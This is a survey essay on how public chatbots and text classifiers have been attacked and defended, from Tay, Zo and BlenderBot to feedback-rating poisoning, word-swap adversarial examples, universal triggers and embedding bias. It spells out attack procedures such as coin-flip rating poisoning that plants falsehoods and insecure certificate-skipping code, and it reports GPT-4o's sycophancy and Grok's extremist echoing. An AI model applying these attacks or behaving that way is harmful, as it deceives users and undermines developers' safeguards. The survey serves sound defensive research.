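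How an incident is classified also depends on the catalogue's purpose. ATLAS is meant to describe attacks, so its entry on Tay lists an attacker, a technique and a goal. The AI Incident Database collects harms, and an automatic classifier there labels the same episode as caused by the AI and the harm as unintentional. Neither entry is based on an inspection of Tay's software.

Outsiders documented users giving Tay, a deployed system, a command that it should not have obeyed, which is closer to the prompt attacks of the 2020s than to corrupted training data. The public evidence therefore doesn't justify calling the attack "poisoning". Tay could have been poisoned, as the Hacker News developer's chatbot was on a small scale.

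The difference matters when choosing a defense. A developer who fears poisoning will stop a chatbot from learning directly from the public, or have someone check the new data before it is used. Neither step would have removed a forgotten "repeat after me" rule or cleaned up the old tweets that Tay may have been repeating since the morning of its launch.

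## Chatbots that learn from the public after Tay

Microsoft's next English-language chatbot avoided the subjects that had caused the scandal over Tay. That made some offensive replies less likely, but it did not help developers who want chatbots to learn from the public even though some people will deliberately teach them badly. Researchers at Facebook (renamed Meta in 2021) worked on both problems between 2019 and 2022. Developers now also use thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks from users to improve chatbots, and attackers can abuse those too.

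### Zo and the cost of avoiding topics

Microsoft launched Zo on the messaging app Kik in December 2016 and also offered it on Facebook Messenger and GroupMe. It programmed Zo to ignore politics and religion, according to an Engadget report quoted in Mind Matters' *The New Politically Correct Chatbot Was Worse?* But in the summer of 2017, BuzzFeed News got Zo to call the Qur'an "very violent" in a conversation about healthcare, and to comment on the capture of Osama bin Laden. Microsoft said it had corrected the errors. A few weeks later, Zo told Business Insider that Windows was spyware.

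Zo also refused to discuss many harmless topics. Chloe Rose Stuart-Ulin, who had been checking in with Zo for more than a year, reported in Quartz in 2018 that it would talk about Christianity but would not engage with any mention of the Middle East, the Qur'an or the Torah, whether friendly or hostile. Zo could therefore rebuff Muslim or Jewish users for bringing up their own faith. Microsoft closed Zo in stages during 2019.

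A blocklist, a list of forbidden words or word fragments, is the crudest way to keep a chatbot off a subject. After Tay, people who built Twitter bots were astonished that Microsoft had apparently not used one. *Let's Talk About Race* (Schlesinger, O'Hara and Taylor, 2018) examines a public blocklist program called wordfilter, which rejects a tweet if any run of letters in it matches an entry on the list. The first four letters of "Pakistan" are a slur against South Asians, so a bot that uses the program can't name the country. The program's author said he was willing to lose words like "Pakistan" and "homogenous" if that kept slurs from getting through.

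Schlesinger and colleagues object that Pakistan is an entire country, and that blocking its name makes its people and their diaspora invisible. They add that a slur's meaning can depend on who is speaking, since some people reclaim words used against them. A program that matches letters can't distinguish reclaimed uses from hostile ones.

Blocklists also miss offensive replies that contain no offensive word. In September 2017 the three researchers talked to Zo about A Tribe Called Red, a Canadian group that mixes hip-hop with First Nations music. Zo remembered the subject several turns later, but when they asked what it thought, in a message with a typing error, it answered "Choctaw", the name of an unrelated people from the south-east of North America. The researchers found the reply racist because it treated thousands of indigenous nations as interchangeable, but no sensible blocklist would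 include the word "Choctaw".

Their criticism of blocklists is persuasive, but their proposals for replacing them are less so. They recommend collecting conversations in which people talk about race in many ways, and building groups of specialised chatbots that can hand a conversation to one another. Both ideas are reasonable, but they tested neither against people trying to provoke the chatbot.

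The company Pandorabots had a simpler safeguard for its chatbot Mitsuku. Its chief executive, Lauren Kunze, told Quartz that the bot could remember details within one conversation, but a human supervisor had to approve anything it learned before it could use the information with everyone. She said trolls from 4chan had tried several times to corrupt Mitsuku and failed. This is the company's own account, but the design does stop one user's lies from reaching others without review. However, the supervisor may have too much to read. At Tay's rate of about 100 tweets a minute, a supervisor would have had less than a second for each.

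### Paying people to attack the filter

A safety classifier can replace the supervisor, at least for obvious cases, if it can handle people trying to fool it. In *Build it Break it Fix it for Dialogue Safety*, Dinan, Humeau and colleagues (2019) started with a classifier trained on comments from Wikipedia discussion pages. They then paid crowdworkers to write messages that the classifier would label safe but the workers considered offensive, meaning unacceptable in a friendly conversation with someone they had just met online. The researchers retrained the classifier on the successful attacks and had the workers attack the new version.

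Each worker could score up to five points, with two tries at each point. The average score was 4.56 against the original classifier, 2.56 after one round of repairs and 1.6 after two. Each round supplied 1,000 offensive messages. The workers soon largely stopped swearing, because the classifier caught it, and turned to negation, figures of speech and remarks that readers need some knowledge of the world to recognise as offensive. Profanity appeared in about 18 per cent of the offensive messages that other workers wrote without trying to fool a classifier, but in only 1.2 per cent of those from the third round.

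Those other messages serve as a control, showing whether the gain came from the attacks or just from more data. Dinan and colleagues measured the classifiers with the F1 score, which combines precision (the share of flagged messages that are offensive) with recall (the share of offensive messages that the classifier flags). On a test set of attacks held back from all three rounds, a classifier trained on 2,400 ordinary offensive messages scored 41.8, and one trained on 2,400 attacks scored 67.6.

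The better-defended classifier also raised more false alarms. Its precision on Wikipedia comments fell from 85 per cent to 71 per cent, meaning that 29 of every 100 comments it flagged were harmless, up from 15. Wordfilter's author accepted the same trade-off in a cruder form.

The workers found the task easier again when they could write the next line of a conversation, and their average score rose to 2.89 even though they faced the strongest classifier. "Yes, you should definitely do it!" is harmless unless it answers someone who asked whether to hurt themselves, and a classifier that sees one message at a time can't distinguish the two cases. Giving the classifier the earlier part of the conversation raised its F1 score on these attacks from 59.0 to 66.4.

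### Attacking the chatbot itself

The workers in that study attacked a filter for human messages. In *Recipes for Safety in Open-domain Chatbots*, Xu, Ju and colleagues (2020) asked workers to goad chatbots into saying something offensive, which is closer to what happened to Tay, and collected 5,784 conversations. Workers tended to begin with swearing, which existing classifiers easily detected. They did better when the instructions suggested open questions about sensitive subjects, and also later in a conversation, apparently because they had worked out the particular bot's weaknesses.

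The researchers trained a classifier on these conversations and used it to check both the messages users sent to a chatbot called BlenderBot and the replies it drafted. If the classifier flagged either one, the software changed the subject to one of 1,087 safe topics, such as paddleboarding. Human judges then rated the replies to 180 hostile conversations that were not in the classifier's training data.

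| Safeguard on BlenderBot | Acceptable replies |
|---|---|
| None | 55% |
| The 2019 classifier of Dinan and colleagues | 78.2% |
| A new classifier without the hostile conversations | 87.2% |
| A new classifier trained on the hostile conversations | 94.4% |

The best classifier cut unacceptable replies from 45% to about 6%, and people did not find the chatbot significantly less engaging. But the hostile messages in this test were fixed in advance, so nobody could study the new system and write new attacks on it. The 2019 study suggests that some of those attacks would have worked.

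A chatbot can avoid unsafe replies by changing the subject so often that it says almost nothing. Xu and colleagues also built versions of the chatbot that learned to change the subject without a separate classifier. One of these hardly ever said anything unsafe in conversations taken from Reddit, but it changed the subject in 97.2 per cent of its replies. In politer conversations it did so in only 0.4 per cent. The researchers also trained a classifier to steer the bot away from politics, religion, drugs, medical advice, sex and relationships. Such a classifier can recognise a subject without relying on a few letters, so the word "Pakistan" need not trigger it, but it will still block a harmless chat about religion. Avoidance is easier to justify for medical advice, where a wrong answer could injure somebody.

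### BlenderBot 3 and its mixed audience

In August 2022 Meta put a much larger successor on a public website for adults in the United States. *BlenderBot 3* (Shuster, Xu and colleagues, 2022) describes a language model with 175 billion parameters that could search the internet and keep notes about a conversation. If a user confirmed that their cat was black, for example, the software might store "I have a black cat" and use the note later.

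Shuster and colleagues deployed their chatbot to learn from its conversations with the public. Paid workers are expensive, and they write what researchers ask for, which may not be what the public wants to talk about. Members of the public supply the right kind of conversation for free, but they may be careless or hostile, and the researchers cite Tay as a warning. They therefore avoided online learning. Meta would collect conversations and retrain the model in large batches, giving engineers time to remove bad data before it could affect the weights. The chatbot's notes and search results could still change individual replies immediately.

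In a companion study, *Learning from data in the mixed adversarial non-adversarial case*, Ju, Xu and colleagues (2022) report that crowdworkers rated 31 per cent of the human messages in a sample from BlenderBot 3 as poor. The crowdworkers rated 42 per cent of these, or about 13 per cent of all the human messages, as rude or inappropriate. The other poor messages were off topic, nonsensical or bad in some other way, so not all unhelpful users were trolls.

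### How to estimate trust for each user

Suppose ten people each label ten messages as safe or unsafe to train a safety classifier. Eight of them answer honestly and correctly, and the other two reverse every label, so 20 of the 100 labels are wrong. A developer who looks at one label at a time knows only that about a fifth of them are wrong. A developer who groups the labels by user can see that all the errors come from two people, whose labels are all wrong.

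The developer doesn't know the right answers, of course, or there would be no need to ask. Ju and colleagues get round this by using the data to check itself:

1. Divide the labelled messages into several parts. Set one part aside, train a model on the others, and have it predict the labels of the part set aside. Repeat until every message has a prediction from a model that did not train on it.
2. Compare each prediction with the user's label.
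3. For each user, work out the share of labels that disagree with the predictions. If it exceeds a chosen threshold, discard everything from that user.
4. For the remaining users, discard only the individual labels that disagree.
5. Train the final classifier on what is left.

The predictions will contain mistakes, but these average out over a user's labels. If the checking model is wrong 10 per cent of the time, it should disagree with an honest user about once in ten labels and with a troll about nine times in ten. The table shows the average results for the ten users, assuming the model's mistakes are independent and the developer removes anyone who disagrees with it more than half the time.

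| Checking model's error rate | What the developer removes | Bad labels removed, of 20 | Good labels lost, of 80 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | Each label that disagrees | 18 | 8 |
| 10% | Each user who mostly disagrees | Nearly 20 | Nearly 0 |
| 30% | Each label that disagrees | 14 | 24 |
| 30% | Each user who mostly disagrees | 17 | 4 |

The advantage depends on having several labels from each person. If a troll opens a new account for every label, there is no record to average, and the method is no better than checking labels one by one. The advantage also depends on trolls being consistent, because someone who labels honestly most of the time and lies about one subject may stay below the threshold.

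A gentler version gives each label a score that blends the evidence about the label with the evidence about the person:

score = α × f(label) + (1 − α) × (average f of the user's other labels)

Here f is the probability that the checking model gives the user's label, and α, which ranges from 0 to 1, sets how much the label itself counts. Suppose a user marks a message as safe and the model gives that label a probability of 0.45. With α at 0.5, the score is 0.675 if the user's other labels average 0.9, but 0.325 if they average 0.2. With a cut-off of 0.5, the developer keeps the label from the reliable user and drops the same label from the unreliable one.

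### What the troll experiments found

Ju and colleagues tested these methods under harsher conditions than the ten-user example. Half of their simulated users were trolls who reversed 80 per cent of their labels, so about 40 per cent of the labels used to train the checking model were wrong. The training set had only 200 messages. The researchers also tried "gaslight" trolls, who submit only subtly offensive messages and mark them all as safe. The table gives the final classifier's error rate, calculated so that guessing would give 50 per cent.

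| What the developer removes | Ordinary trolls | Gaslight trolls |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 31% | 21% |
| Suspicious labels | 19% | 31% |
| Suspicious users | 23% | 38% |
| Suspicious users, then suspicious labels | 12% | 28% |
| Labels with a low blended score | 15% | 30% |
| Exactly the bad labels, with the answers known | 8% | 5% |

The researchers conclude that methods based on users work best, which is true of the combined method in the fourth row. Removing users entirely did worse than removing single labels, though, because even the trolls labelled a fifth of their messages correctly and there was little data to spare. The combined method caught 83 per cent of the bad labels, but nearly half of the labels it removed were good. Even with so little data, losing good labels was better than keeping bad ones.

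Xu and colleagues tried cleaning a chatbot's Reddit training text by removing every user who triggered a safety classifier in more than 12 per cent of their posts. This left 30 per cent of the text, yet the chatbot was less safe than one trained after removing offensive posts individually, which left 70 per cent. Many people who are usually polite are occasionally offensive, and filtering by user keeps their offensive posts.

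Every method that removed data made the results worse against gaslight trolls. The checking model had never seen a subtly offensive message with the correct label, so it tended to reproduce the trolls' labels and flag the wrong data as unreliable. This is a serious weakness because public chatbots often face the same situation. Most users don't label anything, and if the developer trains on their messages as examples of good conversation, every insult is treated as safe.

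For the real BlenderBot 3 conversations, Ju and colleagues avoided the problem by using a safety classifier already trained on other people's data. On 527 messages from 81 conversations, the blended score identified bad messages more accurately than the classifier did when it assessed each message alone. So a user's record helps outside the laboratory if the developer already has a reliable classifier. The sample is small, and the researchers didn't test whether errors would build up over repeated retraining.

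### False knowledge planted with thumbs-up clicks

Most modern chatbots let users rate a reply with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, and some developers use those ratings in later training. In *LLM Hypnosis*, Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025) found a way to attack this kind of training, even though it looks safer than learning from users' messages because users only rate replies that the model writes.

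In the main example, the attacker wants a model to treat an invented animal, the wag, as real. The attacker asks the model to flip a coin and, depending on the result, to reply either that a wag is an African jungle animal or that no such species exists. The attacker clicks thumbs-up each time the model gives the false reply and thumbs-down each time it gives the true one. The attacker can reward only what the model actually writes, so the coin flip serves to make it write the false reply some of the time. If the model always gave that reply, the reward would have little left to change.

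The developer then trains on the ratings. One of the methods in the study, called KTO, uses this measure of how much likelier a reply y to a prompt x has become since training began:

r = log [P(y given x, new model) / P(y given x, old model)]

For each rating, training reduces a loss of 1 − σ(fβ(r − z)), where f is +1 for a thumbs-up and −1 for a thumbs-down, β sets the strength of the effect, and z measures how far the model has drifted overall. After a thumbs-up, the loss falls as r rises, so training makes the false sentence more probable. The attacker can also add the question "What is a Wag?" to the end of the coin-flip prompt, which helps the model link the false answer to the question even in prompts that don't mention a coin.

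Hillel and colleagues ran the attack on open models with 7 billion parameters, and their main results come from one called Zephyr. The attacker supplied 200 of the 2,000 ratings in the training set. Zephyr chose the false statement about wags over the true one 5 per cent of the time before training and 51 per cent afterwards, or 65 per cent if the attacker had added the question. The rate for false financial news rose from 34 to about 81 per cent. Zephyr's score on a general knowledge test barely changed, so a developer who checked only that score would not have noticed the attack.

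Honest ratings did little to dilute the attack. With 100 poisoned ratings among 10,000 ordinary ones, Zephyr still chose the false news 73 per cent of the time. The researchers suggest this is because the attacker's ratings all push the model in one direction, while the honest ones concern other subjects and don't counteract them. If that is right, a large user base offers little protection, and developers should worry about how many ratings one person can submit rather than their share of the total.

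These figures come from questions with two answers to choose from, which make the attacker's task easier. When the researchers simply asked what a wag was, Zephyr went back to its old answer, even after training on sets of 5,000 ratings with 40 per cent poisoned. With 5,000 poisoned ratings out of 10,000, it gave the false answer 16 per cent of the time, but an attack on that scale would be hard to hide. The researchers also tried a second training method, DPO, and describe its results as comparable, but the figures they give are much lower, at 11 per cent with a choice of answers and 5 per cent without.

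The attack on computer code is more worrying. The attacker rewarded programs that switch off the check on a website's security certificate, which lets an eavesdropper intercept the data. When 200 of the 2,000 ratings were poisoned, Zephyr wrote the insecure version in 60 per cent of its answers to open-ended programming requests. The researchers think this worked better than inventing an animal because the model could already write both versions of the program, so the ratings only had to make the insecure one more likely rather than override what the model had learned.

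Unlike the public evidence about Tay, these experiments clearly show poisoning. The ratings changed the weights, and the change affected people who had never seen the attacker's prompts. But nobody has shown this on a commercial chatbot. When the researchers asked GPT-5 to flip the coin, it gave the false reply 43 per cent of the time, but they could not retrain it. A company may also filter ratings in ways that outsiders can't see. The researchers did not test trust scores for users, which might well catch one account that keeps rewarding falsehoods after coin flips, but probably not a hundred accounts that each do it twice.

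### When honest users teach the wrong lesson

User ratings can also make a model worse without an attacker. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a model behind ChatGPT, and the new version flattered people and agreed with them far too readily. The fault was in the retrained model's weights, and OpenAI fixed it within days by going back to an earlier version. In an account published that May, the company said the update had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. It believed that this and other changes had together weakened the main signal that had been keeping the flattery in check.

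Trust scores would not have helped OpenAI, because they identify people whose answers differ from everyone else's, and here ordinary users were sincerely rewarding replies they liked. If all ten people in the earlier example prefer to hear that their business plan is brilliant, none of them stands out. A developer has to detect the problem another way, such as by testing directly for flattery before release.

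### Grok in July 2025

In July 2025 Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, posted antisemitic messages and praise for Hitler on X, formerly Twitter. The posts resembled Tay's. xAI said that a change to the software around the model had brought back old instructions, including ones telling Grok to reflect the tone of the posts it was answering and not to be afraid of offending people. Grok then echoed extremist posts by users. According to xAI, the underlying language model was not at fault, which would mean that users had not trained it to write such messages.

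If xAI's explanation is correct, only the instructions and the context had changed and Grok had learned nothing from the trolls, so none of the methods for cleaning training data would have prevented the posts. The explanation comes from the company itself, but it gives a specific cause, which Microsoft's never did. xAI removed the old instructions and did not have to retrain the model.

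## Misleading a model by swapping a few words, 2018 to 2020

Between 2018 and 2020, researchers wrote programs that replaced a few words in a text with near-synonyms until a classifier changed its answer. The altered text was meant to keep the same meaning for a human reader. The crowdworkers who attacked Dinan and colleagues' safety classifier had to think of every new wording themselves.

Most of the experiments used film reviews, which a classifier labels positive or negative, because it is easy to check how a person would label them. The same programs can also attack classifiers that detect fake news, spam or abuse.

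### Why "cheaper" is a neighbour of "expensive"

An attacker can use word embeddings to find substitutes for a word by choosing the words whose vectors are closest to it. Some of these are opposites of the original, because words like "good" and "bad" appear in similar contexts. Mrkšić, Ó Séaghdha and colleagues (2016), in *Counter-fitting Word Vectors to Linguistic Constraints*, list the five nearest GloVe neighbours of "expensive" as "pricey", "cheaper", "costly", "overpriced" and "inexpensive". Swapping "good" for "bad" would change the classifier's answer, but it would also change a reader's answer, so it would not expose a mistake.

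Mrkšić and colleagues were not thinking about attacks. They wanted to stop restaurant-finding chatbots from confusing cheap places with expensive ones. Their method, counter-fitting, takes finished vectors and adjusts them with the help of lists of synonyms and antonyms. With the settings they chose, it minimises

Σ max(0, cos(u, w)) + Σ (1 − cos(s, t)) + Σ max(0, d′ − d)

where cos is cosine similarity. The first sum runs over pairs of opposites and pushes them apart until they are at right angles. The second runs over pairs of synonyms and pulls them together. The third runs over words that were close to begin with, and penalises any increase from their old distance d to their new distance d′, so that the adjustment doesn't destroy what the vectors had already captured.

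The lists contained 12,802 pairs of opposites and 31,828 pairs of synonyms, and the whole adjustment took less than two minutes on a laptop. Afterwards the neighbours of "expensive" were "costly", "pricy", "overpriced", "pricey" and "afford". "Afford" is a poor substitute, but the opposites were gone. On a standard set of word pairs that people had ranked by similarity of meaning, the correlation between GloVe's ranking and theirs rose from 0.41 to 0.58, still well below the average of 0.78 for an individual person's ranking.

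### How the search works

The attacker in these studies has black-box access to the classifier, and also sees how confident it is in each answer. A typical program then works like this:

1. Delete each word in turn and note how far the classifier's confidence falls. If a review scores 0.90 for "negative", and 0.60 without the word "dull", then "dull" has an importance of 0.30.
2. Take the most important word and list its nearest neighbours in the counter-fitted vectors.
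3. Discard neighbours that don't fit the sentence, such as a noun in place of a verb.
4. Try each remaining word. If one of them changes the classifier's answer, stop.
5. Otherwise keep the substitute that lowers the confidence most, and go on to the next word.

Alzantot, Sharma and colleagues (2018), in *Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples*, used a more elaborate search called a genetic algorithm. It keeps 60 altered versions of a review. In each round it picks pairs of versions, favouring those closest to fooling the classifier, mixes their words at random and replaces one more word in the result. The candidates for each replacement are the word's eight nearest neighbours, which a language model narrows to the four that best fit the context.

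In one example, a classifier was 78 per cent confident that a review complaining of "terrible acting" was negative. The program changed "terrible" to "horrific" or "horrifying", "considered" to "regarded" and "kids" to "youngsters", and the classifier then called the review positive. The attack succeeded on 97 per cent of the film reviews that the classifier had labelled correctly, and changed 14.7 per cent of the words on average. A simpler search that made one greedy substitution after another succeeded on 52 per cent. On a second task, in which a model decides whether one sentence follows from another, the attack's success rate was 70 per cent, partly because a nine-word sentence has few words to change.

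Both of these models were fairly small networks. In *Is BERT Really Robust?*, Jin, Jin and colleagues (2019) attacked BERT, a much stronger language model that Google had released in 2018. Their program, TextFooler, follows the five steps above, but also compares vectors for the whole sentence before and after each swap and rejects the swap if they differ too much. BERT's accuracy on film reviews fell from 90.9 to 13.6 per cent after TextFooler changed 6.1 per cent of the words. On reviews from the website Yelp, it fell from 97.0 to 6.6 per cent.

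Much of TextFooler's effect comes from choosing the right words to replace. When Jin and colleagues replaced the same share of words in short film reviews but chose them at random, BERT still classified 68.3 per cent of the reviews correctly, compared with 11.5 per cent when TextFooler chose the words. They also found that the attack could easily make a classifier label a real news article as fake, but had much more trouble making it label a fake article as real, which is the result a propagandist would want.

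TextFooler also needed an average of 1,134 queries to BERT for each full-length film review, and BERT's confidence score for every query, so a service that reveals only its final answer or limits the number of requests should be harder to attack. Developing the altered text on a different model doesn't help much, since a simpler network correctly classified 84.1 per cent of the film reviews that had fooled BERT.

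### Whether the altered text means the same

Both teams asked people to check the results. Alzantot and colleagues showed altered reviews to 20 volunteers, and 92.3 per cent of their answers matched the original label. The volunteers also rated how much the altered reviews differed from the originals, from 1 for "very similar" to 4 for "very different". The average was 2.23, which the researchers call small, though it is close to the middle of the scale. Jin and colleagues reported a similarity score of 0.91 out of 1 for short film reviews.

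In *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language*, Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020) argued that earlier researchers had asked judges the wrong questions, because two sentences that differ by a few words look similar even if the difference reverses their meaning. They asked judges to rate from 1 to 5 how far they agreed that the changes preserved the meaning, and required an average of at least 4 ("agree"). TextFooler scored 3.28 and the genetic attack 2.70. A grammar checker found more errors in the altered text than in the original for 50 per cent of TextFooler's examples and 32 per cent of the genetic attack's.

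One of TextFooler's supposed successes turned "a riveting and surprisingly romantic ride" into "a baffling and surprisingly sappy motorbike". BERT classified the new version as negative, and many people would agree. The substitutions went wrong partly because the embeddings have one vector per word, so the program can't distinguish "ride" meaning the experience of watching a film from "ride" meaning a trip on the road. Counter-fitting, which moves the vectors of opposites apart, doesn't solve this problem.

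Morris and colleagues then ran TextFooler's search with stricter limits. They required a cosine similarity of at least 0.9 between the old and new words and at least 0.98 between the original and altered sentences, and rejected any swap that added a grammatical error.

| Texts given to BERT | Meaning preserved (1 to 5), original limits | Stricter limits | Attack success, original limits | Stricter limits |
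|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full-length film reviews | 3.41 | 4.06 | 85.0% | 13.9% |
| Yelp reviews | 3.05 | 3.94 | 93.2% | 5.3% |
| Short film reviews | 3.37 | 4.18 | 86.6% | 10.6% |

Most of the published success therefore came from loose synonyms. When the researchers dropped only the word-similarity rule, the success rate on full-length film reviews rose back to 87.1 per cent. Some attacks still worked under the strict limits. In one, changing "film" to "films" made BERT classify a review as positive even though it told people to skip the film and buy the soundtrack.

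Others have found TextFooler's text better than this. In *Elephant in the Room* (2020), judges in one test rated it slightly more fluent than the originals. A later survey of readers, *How do humans perceive adversarial text?* (2023), supports Morris and colleagues, concluding that human readers would notice a significant portion of such examples. In *Contrasting Human- and Machine-Generated Word-Level Adversarial Examples for Text Classification* (2021), crowdworkers made the swaps themselves, seeing the classifier's response to each change, and found many that kept the meaning. Their texts read no more naturally than those of the best programs, but the crowdworkers needed far fewer attempts.

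Whether an attack needs correct grammar depends on the attacker's goal. Morris and colleagues point out that a student trying to evade a plagiarism checker needs it. A troll trying to get an insult past a safety classifier only needs the text to remain insulting. For chatbots, the finding about lost meaning therefore weakens the early claims more than the finding about grammar.

### Training on altered examples

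Adversarial training, the obvious defence, did surprisingly little against word swaps. It means retraining the classifier on successful attacks, as Dinan and colleagues did. Alzantot and colleagues added 1,000 altered reviews to the training data, and the retrained classifier got nearly all of those right but was no harder to attack with new ones. Jin and colleagues saw a small gain, with BERT's accuracy under attack on short film reviews rising from 11.5 to 18.7 per cent. Morris and colleagues found no significant change.

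One likely reason is the number of possible attacks. With a handful of substitutes for each word, a typical film review in the standard collection has about 10³¹ altered versions, according to *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions* (Jia, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2019). A training set can contain only a tiny fraction of them.

Treating all neighbouring words as the same word would remove the problem, but it would also merge words with very different meanings. When Jia and colleagues linked each word in a vocabulary of 50,000 to its counter-fitted neighbours, then to their neighbours, and so on, 19,122 words ended up in a single group, including "good", "bad", "excellent" and "terrible".

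### What a certificate guarantees

Jia and colleagues instead looked for a mathematical proof that no permitted combination of swaps would produce a wrong answer. As an invented example, suppose a classifier adds up a score for each word and calls a review positive if the total is above zero. In the review "Great film", "great" scores 3 and its two permitted substitutes score 2 and 4, so this position contributes between 2 and 4. "Film" and its one substitute contribute between −1 and 0. The total must therefore lie between 1 and 4, which proves that the review stays positive in all six combinations without testing each one.

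A real network has several layers and uses hundreds of numbers for each word. The method, interval bound propagation, calculates the lowest and highest possible value of every number in one layer, then uses these to bound the next. It uses the worst value of each number separately, even if no actual word has all those values at once. It may therefore fail to certify a review that is safe, but it never certifies an unsafe one.

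An ordinary classifier almost never earns a certificate, because the bounds become too wide. The researchers therefore trained their networks to reduce

(1 − κ) × ordinary loss + κ × upper bound on the worst-case loss

where κ, between 0 and 1, sets how much the worst case counts. Their best film-review classifier was certifiably right on 74.2 per cent of test reviews. The genetic attack reduced it to 75.0 per cent, so the guarantee was close to the best that any proof could have given. The same attack reduced a normally trained network to 7.9 per cent and one trained on random substitutions to 35.2 per cent.

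The defence lowered the classifier's accuracy on unaltered reviews from 89 to 81 per cent, a trade-off that is worthwhile only if attacks are common or harmful. Each pass through the training data also took two to four times as long.

The certificate covers only the substitutes on the list, not inserted or deleted words, spelling tricks or a complete paraphrase. If the list contains a bad synonym, the classifier has to give the same answer even where the swap changes the meaning. This is another form of the problem Morris and colleagues complained about.

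Interval bounds also failed on larger models. According to *Certified Robustness Against Natural Language Attacks by Causal Intervention* (2022), they grow exponentially with the number of layers and were useless for BERT. The paper reports 76.45 per cent certified accuracy on film reviews with a different method. Researchers working on large models have mostly turned to randomised smoothing, which makes many randomly altered copies of the input and combines the model's answers. *CluCERT* (2025) applied this to language models, including the older ChatGPT-3.5, with 1,000 altered copies of each input, which is a lot of computation for a chatbot that has to answer at once.

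### From classifiers to text generators

An attacker has to work out a new word swap for each text, but Wallace, Feng and colleagues (2019), in *Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP*, found short strings that work when added to almost any input. Their program starts with a repeated filler word and uses white-box access to the model to calculate which replacement token would push it furthest towards the wanted output, averaged over a batch of texts. Three added words cut a sentiment classifier's accuracy on positive reviews from 86.2 to 29.1 per cent. The researchers then attacked GPT-2, an early text generator from OpenAI, by searching for a string that made racist sentences more probable. With a six-token string in front, 63 of 100 samples contained an explicitly racist statement, and the same string worked about as well on a version of GPT-2 three times the size.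 The strings were gibberish and so easy to spot, but *Universal Adversarial Attacks with Natural Triggers for Text Classification* (2020) presented some that read naturally. This was a step towards the adversarial prompts later used against chatbots.

### Word swaps and today's language models

Researchers still treat word substitution as an unsolved problem. *From Insight to Exploit* (2025) applies such attacks to large language models that classify text by following a written instruction, without training for the task. *Language Models That Walk the Talk* (2025) warns that synonyms and paraphrases can manipulate models used for content moderation, but the studies it cites as evidence were published between 2018 and 2020, before ChatGPT existed. They support the general warning, but neither they nor TextFooler's success against BERT shows how often a 2026 model would be fooled. The closest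 modern counterpart to the models attacked in this early work is probably the safety classifier that checks a chatbot's messages, since it is often a smaller model and has to give one of a few fixed answers.

The definition of an acceptable swap has changed less than the models have. *S-GBT* (2026), a method for certifying classifiers, still treats a word's nearest neighbours in an embedding space as its synonyms, so its guarantees depend on how well those neighbours match real synonyms.

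## Editing a corpus to change what a word means, 2020

The word-swap attacks relied on the neighbours an embedding already gave a word. In 2020 Schuster and colleagues showed that an attacker can choose those neighbours by adding text to the embedding's training corpus. They named the attack after Humpty Dumpty, who tells Alice in *Through the Looking-Glass* that a word means what he chooses it to mean.

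Embeddings also pick up associations that nobody planted. Researchers had already measured these associations and traced some to particular documents. Their results help explain why the attack works.

### What embeddings absorb without an attacker

Psychologists use the Implicit Association Test to measure how strongly people connect two ideas. People sort words faster when they have to pair flowers with pleasant words and insects with unpleasant ones than when they have to do the reverse. Caliskan, Bryson and Narayanan (2017), in *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora contain human-like biases*, adapted the test to word embeddings, using cosine similarity in place of reaction time. Each word w gets a score

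s(w) = average cos(w, pleasant words) − average cos(w, unpleasant words)

If "rose" has an average similarity of 0.4 to the pleasant words and 0.1 to the unpleasant ones, its score is 0.3. The result for the whole test is an effect size:

(average s of the flowers − average s of the insects) / standard deviation of s over all of them

Caliskan and colleagues found every bias they looked for in a ready-made file of GloVe vectors, trained on 840 billion tokens of web text. The vectors associated pleasant words with flowers more than with insects (an effect size of 1.50, where the maximum is 2) and with European American names more than with African American names (1.41). They also associated men's names with careers and women's names with family (1.81).

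Caliskan and colleagues also tested the names from an experiment in which economists sent out nearly 5,000 résumés that were identical except for the applicant's name. Applicants with European American names were 50 per cent more likely to be offered an interview, and in the embedding those names were closer to pleasant words. The researchers warn that a program for screening résumés could pick up the same prejudice.

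The effect sizes cannot be compared with human scores, because they describe variation between words rather than between people. They may also be too high. *A Multilingual Perspective on Probing Gender Bias* (2024) cites a 2019 proof that the test systematically overestimates bias.

Some of the associations are accurate. For 50 occupations, the closeness of the occupation's name to female words correlated at 0.90 with the percentage of American workers in that job who were women. In *Language necessarily contains human biases*, a Princeton CITP blog post on the draft paper, Narayanan argues that an algorithm can't easily distinguish facts like these from prejudices, so removing bias from the vectors must also remove some of their meaning. He would rather leave the vectors alone and control how a system acts on them. The computer scientist Hal Daumé III objected in the comments that "doctor"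 may be correlated with men without maleness being part of the word's meaning.

Another commenter pointed out that an angry article about the link between men and programming would probably strengthen that link in any embedding trained on it. Co-occurrence counts record which words appear together, not what the writer thinks about them, so an attacker's text doesn't need to be persuasive or even make sense.

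### Tracing an association to particular articles

To find out which documents an association comes from, Brunet, Alkalay-Houlihan and colleagues (2018), in *Understanding the Origins of Bias in Word Embeddings*, defined a document's contribution as

bias of the embedding trained on everything − bias of the embedding trained without that document

Computing this directly would mean retraining the embedding once for every document, and their larger corpus held 20 years of *New York Times* articles, so the researchers used an approximation. GloVe's table of counts is the sum of one small table per document, so one document's counts are easy to subtract. They then held the neighbour vectors fixed and calculated how far the vector of each word in the association test would move. When they removed whole sets of documents and retrained the embedding, their predictions correlated almost perfectly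 with the results (r² of at least 0.985).

They focused on the tendency of science words to be closer to male terms and arts words to female ones. In a corpus of simplified Wikipedia articles, removing the ten most influential documents cut the effect size by 40 per cent. Removing ten documents chosen by a simpler method based on counts cut it by only 4 per cent. In the *New York Times* corpus, removing 0.07 per cent of the articles reversed the association, while removing articles at random made no significant difference.

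The researchers had chosen the articles for their effect on GloVe, but removing 10,000 of them, less than 1 per cent of the corpus, also lowered word2vec's effect size from 1.35 to 0.11. Accuracy on analogy questions did not noticeably change in either embedding. This is some evidence against Narayanan's view that removing bias must harm meaning, although analogies are a crude test of meaning. The result also suggests that a developer who checked only the analogies would miss a deliberate change of the same size.

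Most of the influential articles were unsurprising. Obituaries of male scientists strengthened the association, and an article about the barriers facing women in astronomy weakened it. But an events guide that mentioned a women's science group strengthened it. Some influential articles contained none of the science or arts words in the test, only synonyms, so they must have affected the association through shared neighbouring words.

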